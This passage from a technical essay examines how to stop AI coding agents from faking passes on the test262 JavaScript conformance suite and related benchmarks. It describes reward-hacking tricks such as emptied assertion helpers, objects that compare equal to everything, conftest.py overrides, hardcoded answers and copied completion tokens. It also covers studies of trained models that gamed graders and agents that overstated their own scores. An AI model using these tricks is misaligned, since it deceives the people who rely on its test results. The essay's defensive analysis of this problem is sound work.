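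The second property can hold only if there are no requests, so if both properties hold, the first passed vacuously. If only the first holds, the design sends requests and acknowledges them.

The same idea would work on test262. The example test from INTERPRETING.md ends with `assert.sameValue(thisVal, undefined)`. A reviewer can change the expected value:

```js
assert.sameValue(thisVal, {});
```

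In JavaScript, `{}` creates a new object, which can't be the same as any value that existed before. The changed test must therefore fail on every engine, including a correct one. For `assert.throws`, the reviewer can replace the expected error type with a newly defined constructor that the code under test never uses. Here is what the changed tests would show for some of the faults described earlier:

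| Fault | Verdict on the changed test | Fault found? |
|---|---|---|
| `assert.sameValue` is empty | pass | yes |
| `===` always returns true | pass | yes |
| The exit status is always 0 | pass | yes |
| `assert.throws` accepts any error | pass | yes |
| `assert.throws` compares names only | fail | no |
| `assert.sameValue` compares with `==` | fail | no |
| `createRealm` returns the current realm | fail | no |

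This method finds checks that have disappeared, but not checks that are too loose. Finding a loose check takes a smaller change, such as replacing an expected 0 with −0.

Each assertion needs to be changed in its own copy of the test, because a script stops at the first error. A sample of a few hundred copies should be enough to find an empty helper that many tests use. A changed test that still passes is worth checking, but the harness isn't necessarily faulty, because the assertion may be in a branch that a correct engine skips.

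### Reading the code for weak checks

Reading code is often cheaper than running it, and programs can do part of the reading. The warnings about weak assertions in Yang and colleagues' benchmark came from a linter, a program that searches source code for suspicious patterns without executing it. It has 21 rules, 14 of them for tests that a trivially wrong program would probably pass. One of these rules flags this test, because any program that exits successfully will pass it:

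```python
def test_help_flag(run_binary):
    result = run_binary(["--help"])
    assert result.returncode == 0
```

Other rules flag a test with no assertions, an assertion that is always true, and an error handler that discards failures. Two rules flag causes of rotten green tests, one an `if` with assertions in only one branch and the other a loop that might run zero times. Another flags a test whose assertions only check that something is absent from the output, such as the one in Ge and colleagues' benchmark that passes if the read tool doesn't work.

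Some of these rules would give too many warnings on test262. For example, the test that assigns 12 to `Object` is valid even though it has no assertion. A runner that reads only the exit status also makes the kind of check the linter rejects, but the assertions inside the engine are supposed to make up for that.

A linter of this kind examines the line that calls an assertion, not the function being called, so `assert.throws(RangeError, ...)` looks like a strong check even if the helper is empty. Two simple rules for the harness files, one against empty functions and one against unused parameters, would flag three of the four weak versions of `assert.throws`, all except the one that compares names.

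The audit by Yao and colleagues relies on an AI agent that reads each solution and can also run it. The agent has a list of seven things to look for:

- expected values copied from the tests
- special cases for the inputs that the tests use
- code that detects when a test is running
- tampering with the harness, for example by making wrong values compare as equal
- an error handler that turns every problem into the error that the tests expect
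- stubs behind the few functions that the tests call
- statements in the agent's log that reveal its intentions

A JavaScript engine could have a problem closely resembling the fifth item. If it reported all of its internal failures as a `TypeError`, it would pass many tests that expect that error.

The auditing agent can reject a solution only by writing a test that fails on the solution and passes on the benchmark's reference solution. A second agent checks that the task requires the tested behaviour. Of 4,487 solutions that had passed their benchmarks, the audit rejected 1,545, or 34.4%. The share ranged from 7.6% to 53.6% across benchmarks. These figures count every violation of a task's requirements, so they are not an estimate of how often agents tamper with tests.

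One of the rejected solutions shows why searching for tampering isn't enough. The task was to fix how a library website moves readers' notes, and the code had to report how many notes it couldn't move because of a conflict. The official test had one conflict, and the solution always reported one. The solution hadn't edited any test files, and the benchmark restored its own copy of the test file before grading. A new test with several conflicts exposed the fault. Yao and colleagues make no claim about what the model intended, partly because the task description mentioned "one failure".

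This kind of audit is expensive. The reported figures imply a cost of about $26,000 for 2,931 solutions on three of the benchmarks, or roughly $9 each. A cheaper version tries each new test on all the other solutions to the same task. It caught 72.4% of the solutions that the full audit had rejected, at 15.4% of the cost, but about half of the solutions it rejected had passed the full audit. Both versions need a reference solution. For a JavaScript engine, the reference could be a mature engine, but only for the features that the mature engine implements correctly.

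## Runners that keep the verdict out of the implementation's hands

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, describe a program that required every passing verdict to come with a written reason, but accepted an empty one. The program has an AI agent repeat a task until a separate checker approves the result. The checker returns a verdict and a reason. To find out whether the reason was empty, the program called the reason's own `strip` method, which normally removes the spaces around a piece of text. But Python lets anyone define a kind of text with a different `strip`:

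```python
class Quiet(str):
    def strip(self):
        return "looks-fine"
```

`Quiet("")` contains no text, but its `strip` method returns some, so the program accepted it as a reason. The project's test for empty reasons called the same method, so it passed too. Calling `str.strip(reason)` fixes this because it always runs Python's built-in version.

Bhardwaj and colleagues call such a check self-attested. A check computes Q(f(s)), where s is the thing being judged, f reads a property of s, and Q tests whether that value is acceptable. The check is self-attested if s can control the value of f(s) whether or not it has the property. In an ordinary test262 test, s is the engine, f(s) is its exit status, and Q accepts only 0. Any program can exit with status 0, so this check is self-attested.

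The researchers found three self-attested checks in their own software, which shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is. In one, which resembles a stubbed host function, a test of an installer used a fake Python interpreter that accepted every installation. Many real systems refuse to install packages that way, so the installer failed on them even though the test passed. After the developers rewrote the test, the old installer failed five of the new version's seven cases.

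Even with a separate runner, the engine can still influence the verdict because it produces the output that the runner reads. But the runner can request a result that nobody could have prepared in advance. If it requests the product of two random numbers without revealing the answer, a program that can't multiply has almost no chance of printing the right value. The runner then checks the engine's output, as the tester in the Protocol Buffers suite does.

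### The controls in js262-faceoff

This principle is harder to apply to test262 because the engine has to execute the assertions. Seconds_0 left the assertions inside the engine and added controls that make a pass harder to fake. Every contestant had the runner's source code, so the controls had to work even against someone who had read it.

For each test, the runner starts the engine with a command like this:

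```
./js262 h_0_k3v9.js h_1_p7qd.js x82mf.js
```

The last file is the test. After some blank lines, it might contain:

```js
assert.sameValue([3, 1, 2].sort()[0], 1);
print("Test262Sentinel:9f2c71");
```

The files whose names start with `h_` are the judge's copies of `assert.js`, `sta.js` and any other harness files the test needs. An agent that emptied a helper in its own copy would therefore not raise its official score.

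The `print` line is the completion sentinel, and its token differs for each case. An ordinary positive test passes only if the engine prints the token and exits with status 0, so a program that exits without doing anything fails.

The runner adds the same kind of line to negative and asynchronous tests, even though they don't need it to pass. If only ordinary positive tests had one, a program that couldn't run JavaScript could pass well over 80% of the suite by searching each file for a token, printing any it found, and otherwise reporting a `SyntaxError`. When every test has a token, a program can't infer the expected result from finding one. The only tests without one are 29 `raw` files, which test262's rules don't allow the runner to change.

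The metadata would also reveal which tests should fail, so the runner replaces it with the same number of blank lines, which keeps the line numbers in error messages correct. It also randomises the file names, because a harness file called `doneprintHandle.js` would show that the test was asynchronous.

Asynchronous tests normally report success by printing a fixed, public string. The runner supplies its own version of `$DONE`, which prints a different random string for each case, so a program can't pass by always printing the public one.

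The 40 computed-output probes are small programs that don't come from test262. Seconds_0 generated new ones with random numbers for every scoring run and worked out the answers on the judge's side. The engine had to print `R=` followed by the correct value. If an engine did well on test262 but badly on the probes, the scoreboard flagged it as a possible cheat. A perfect score on the probes doesn't rule out errors, because an engine that got 7% of such calculations wrong would have about a 5% chance of answering all 40 correctly.

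Seconds_0 scored the engines on separate, clean machines and restricted network access before fetching each submission. Each engine ran in a sandbox that stopped it from using the network, reading the test262 folder or writing to the folder containing the test. It therefore couldn't download another engine, look up the original test or change the files of a later test. Seconds_0 scored one incomplete run, by Gemini 3.5 Flash, on the operator's own computer without the sandbox.

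Later rounds of the contest show why it matters who runs the checker, even when nobody cheats. In the third round, each agent tried to improve the same engine and lost its whole score if the new version failed more than one case that the old one had passed. The agents could run the official checker themselves. Claude Opus 4.7, working with parallel sub-agents, ran it on 3,000 cases and recorded a pass, but the judge's full run found 128 new failures in each build. A random sample of 3,000 would have missed all 128 only about 1% of the time, so the engine may have changed after the check. In the fifth round, a full run on Gemini's own machine reported 17,298 new failures in a mid-session build, while the judge found 7 in the final version.

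When the agents built their engines from scratch, they estimated their scores much more accurately. The largest overestimate was only about 0.7 percentage points.

### How Seconds_0 checked the runner

Before accepting any scores, Seconds_0 tested the runner with 54 unit tests. They covered how it prepares the files, handles timeouts and classifies results. They also checked that cases the runner never reached count as failures, so a crash during scoring can't inflate the percentage.

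Seconds_0 also wrote several stub engines that tried to cheat, and compared their results on the probes with those of Node.js:

| Program | Result |
|---|---|
| Exits with status 0 and does nothing else | scores 0 |
| Finds the tokens in the staged files and prints them | passes positive tests, but no probes and no negative tests apart from possible `raw` ones |
| Looks for metadata to recognise negative tests | passes no negative tests apart from possible `raw` ones |
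| Prints the sentinel without running the test | passes no probes |
| Node.js | passes all the probes |

The sentinel does little against deliberate cheating. The program that copies tokens passes the positive tests, so it would score at least the 79% that the empty program got under the early rules, but the probes detect it.

A stricter runner could also fail good engines. QuickJS-NG's score changed by no more than 0.08%, or about 70 cases, after Seconds_0 added the controls, so they seem to have little effect on a working engine. Seconds_0 then ran Node.js with both this runner and the official one on 1,855 cases from selected parts of the suite, about 2% of the total. Seconds_0 attributed every disagreement to how the official runner lists tests, loads modules or defines `$262`, or to differences in error types, and found no fault in the new runner.

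The stub engines are weaker evidence because Seconds_0 designed both them and the controls. They show that the runner stops the cheats Seconds_0 thought of. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how misleading such a test can be. Their repaired checkers accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, but when the team damaged the work in new ways, the same checkers, unchanged, accepted 23.3%.

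### What each control can establish

The table shows what we can conclude about the engine from a successful result under each control. It includes must-fail tests for comparison, although they were not among the contest's controls.

| Control | The engine ran the code | It reached the end | It computed a correct value | It would have reported a failed assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's harness files | no | no | no | no, but they rule out edited helpers |
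| Completion sentinel | yes, unless it copied the token | yes, unless it copied the token | no | no |
| Same trailer on every non-raw test | no | no | no | no |
| Removed metadata | no | no | no | no |
| Random file names | no | no | no | no |
| Asynchronous tokens | yes, unless it copied the token | yes, unless it copied the token | no | no |
| Computed-output probes | yes, for the probes | yes, for the probes | yes, for the probes | no |
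| Separate scoring machines | no | no | no | no |
| Must-fail tests | no | no | no | yes, for the helpers they use |

The controls with "no" in every column are still useful because they make it harder to fake the evidence the other controls rely on.

None of the contest's controls shows that a failed assertion would have been reported. This is an inference from how the controls work; Seconds_0 did not test it. An engine whose `assert.sameValue` never throws still prints the token after a wrong answer. If the rest of the engine works, it also passes the probes, because the judge checks the values they print and doesn't require any assertion to fail.

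The negative tests offer some protection. Up to 66 of them are meant to produce something other than a syntax error during parsing, and some of these must end in an uncaught error at run time. An engine that lost every run-time error would fail those tests, but an engine with a fault that affected only the assertion helpers could still pass them.

A cheating engine could exploit the same gap. It would run each test normally, but if an error other than a syntax error occurred, it would find the token in the file, print it and exit with status 0. Because it can run JavaScript, it would pass the probes, unlike the stub engines that Seconds_0 tried. A careful review of its source code would probably find the trick.

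Seconds_0 lists ten threats to the contest's validity, but an engine that fails to report failed assertions isn't among them. The closest is undetected gaming. Seconds_0 says that the controls make gaming harder but don't prove that none took place, and that the reviews of logs and source code were not exhaustive. Seconds_0 also warns that a conformance score can't distinguish an engine that fails openly from one that quietly computes wrong answers. The probes help tell them apart, but only for the kinds of calculation they contain.

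None of this suggests that a contestant's assertions were broken. Anyone with the logs could partly check this by counting the failures whose error output starts with `Test262Error`. If there are many, the engine can report at least some failed assertions.

For a future contest, the runner could combine the probes with must-fail tests by generating pairs like this one, with each line in its own file:

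```js
assert.sameValue(48213 + 977, 49190);
assert.sameValue(48213 + 977, 49191);
```

A working engine passes the test with the correct sum and fails the one with the wrong sum. An engine passes both if `assert.sameValue` is empty or if it copies the token after an error. A program that rejects everything fails both. Random numbers and file names would make the pairs hard to recognise, but each helper would need its own pairs.

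One experiment in *Bounded Loops* uses a similar precaution. Its script prints no results until one known set-up has succeeded and another has failed. *Silent Success* (2026) explains why such controls are needed. A check that never reports a problem produces the same output whether the system is healthy or the check has stopped examining anything.

### Comparing values outside the submission

If a runner can compare the values itself, it doesn't matter whether the submission's assertions work. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used two evaluators that show the difference. The default evaluator puts the submitted files in a folder, adds a test file and runs pytest, a common testing tool for Python. Pytest executes the submitted code in its own process and loads submitted configuration files. A submission can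 therefore pass without solving the problem in three ways:

- it ends the process with a success status before pytest can record a failed assertion
- it returns an object that compares as equal to everything
- it includes a configuration file, `conftest.py`, that changes failures into passes

The object that equals everything works like `Quiet`, because in both cases the check calls a method that the judged object supplies.

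The strict evaluator loads the submission in an isolated subprocess, calls its function directly, and compares the text of each returned value with the expected answer. If the submission ends the process early, it returns no value and fails. A returned object can't change the result of the comparison, because both sides are ordinary strings. `conftest.py` has no effect because the strict evaluator doesn't use pytest.

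Hu and colleagues trained four models with the default evaluator's verdict as part of the reward and used the strict evaluator only to check the results. In one experiment, where the instructions described the three tricks, the pass rate rose on the default evaluator during training but stayed near zero on the strict one. Instructions that forbade the tricks delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it.

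The strict evaluator can also reject a submission for reasons unrelated to cheating, so the researchers counted a submission as a cheat only if it passed the default evaluator, failed the strict one and contained one of the known tricks. They inspected 400 of these submissions by hand and agreed with the label every time.

An isolated evaluator doesn't prevent a program from storing the expected answers. In another experiment, most of the Qwen models' passes on the strict evaluator came from hardcoding the answers to the test cases. New inputs are a better defence. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), which measures how much AI agents can speed up programs, generates the inputs for the final grade from a secret random seed. In a test with fixed inputs, one program appeared to run 5,309 times faster because it had saved an earlier result, but with new inputs it was 20 times faster.

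*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) applies the same separation to existing benchmarks. Its framework, SplitBench, copies an agent's finished work into a fresh environment, where an adapter runs it and reports the outputs. A separate program called the Oracle holds the expected answers and decides the verdict. Even if the agent's code takes over its environment, the answers aren't stored there.

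The researchers converted 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks, and SplitBench agreed with the original graders on 98.7% of the agents' attempts. The original graders accepted 230 of 429 attacks and SplitBench accepted none, but this comparison favours SplitBench because the researchers required each converted task to reject its attacks. A more informative trial used agents that could read the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of the completed attempts, and most of the rest exploited weak tests in the original tasks, which a separate judge can't fix.

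Converting all of test262 this way would be hard. Its expected answers are public, so the Oracle would need to vary the inputs instead of keeping the answers secret. Many tests of `Math` or `String` could work like that, but a test of whether two variables refer to the same object depends on a comparison that only the engine can make. For those tests, must-fail cases are still the more practical check.

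### Trusted checkers and pinned files

Some kinds of work allow a much more thorough outside check. In *AutoformBench* (2026), agents write mathematics in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can verify. When an agent finishes, the grader makes a new copy of the project from trusted files and replaces only one file and one folder with the agent's versions, which discards any changes the agent made elsewhere.

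A tool called Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox. It checks that each theorem keeps its original wording, that fixed definitions have not changed, and that the proof uses only permitted assumptions. A second, independent checker verifies every accepted proof. The agent's report and build result don't affect the verdict.

Test262 can't establish conformance the way a proof establishes a theorem, because each test shows only how an engine behaves in one case. But a reviewer can easily work from a clean copy by taking test262 and a runner from a trusted source and adding only the engine and the host code it needs. *CheckerBench* (2026) does something similar with programs that search source code for bugs. For one of the tools it supports, the verifier itself compiles the agent's submission in a fixed environment.

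*BOXBOX* (2026), a set of instructions for building benchmarks, requires the verifier to have its own unchangeable copy of the material it runs, but allows the agent to see the original. This suits test262, whose harness files are public.

A cryptographic hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents. Even a small edit produces a different value, so a hash can show whether the file has changed. CheckerBench records a hash of each submission, and *Veritas* (2026), a system in which agents write verifiers, records a hash of every input. Seconds_0 recorded hashes of the case list and each engine, along with the test262 revision identifier, which lets anyone retrieve the same `assert.js`.

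A reviewer could therefore compare the hash of a project's `assert.js` with that of the official file. A difference isn't necessarily a violation, because Test262 allows developers to override harness functions, but the project should explain it. The reviewer also has to calculate the hash independently, because if the agent's runner both loads the file and reports its hash, it could load an emptied file and report the official value. Bhardwaj and colleagues similarly note that a hash in their own records could show that nobody had altered an entry, but not that the entry was true.

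A correct hash shows only which file the engine received. The engine could still recognise `assert.js` and use its own built-in helpers instead, or execute the file incorrectly.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also point out that a separate checker may make the same mistakes as the program it checks, especially if one AI model wrote both. If a model gets a rule of JavaScript wrong, it could repeat the mistake in both an engine and a runner. Testing the runner with engines that other people wrote, as Seconds_0 did, makes this less likely.

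### What the controls cost

Seconds_0 lists nine ways the contest's runner departs from the official rules, and doesn't claim that its scores measure official test262 conformance. For example, the runner doesn't enforce the phase of negative tests, which makes it more lenient because an engine that reports a `SyntaxError` too late can pass.

Adding a line to every test can also change what the test means. Consider a hypothetical negative test that ends like this:

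```js
$DONOTEVALUATE();
if (true)
```

The code is invalid because nothing follows the `if`. The sentinel supplies the missing statement, so the code becomes valid and a correct engine fails the test. QuickJS-NG's nearly unchanged score suggests that such cases are rare, though gains and losses could have cancelled out.

The additional machinery can also fail. Seconds_0 tested each engine in two builds, one of which used AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors and reserves a very large range of memory addresses. In the first run of the probes, Seconds_0 applied the ordinary memory limit to this build, so every engine stopped at startup and scored 0 out of 40, and the scoreboard flagged them all as possible cheats. After Seconds_0 corrected the limit and scored every engine again, the flags disappeared and the main results didn't change.

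In the fourth round, an incorrect file path made every case fail, and the judge's software reported about 90,436 new failures for each contestant. The identical, implausible totals revealed the mistake before Seconds_0 recorded any verdicts. A bug that made every engine look slightly better would have been much harder to notice.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if a submission must pass both an old check and a new one, the new check can't cause more wrong submissions to pass, but it can cause more correct ones to fail. The faulty probes are an example of the second effect. The result doesn't apply to a runner that also removes a check, as this one did when it dropped the phase of negative tests.

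Seconds_0 acknowledges that a program can copy the sentinel, or any other marker in the test's source, without running the test, and that no scheme of this kind can prevent it. If the runner replaced the token with a calculation, a program would have to execute some JavaScript to print the right value, but a cheating engine could still skip the test and run only the last line.
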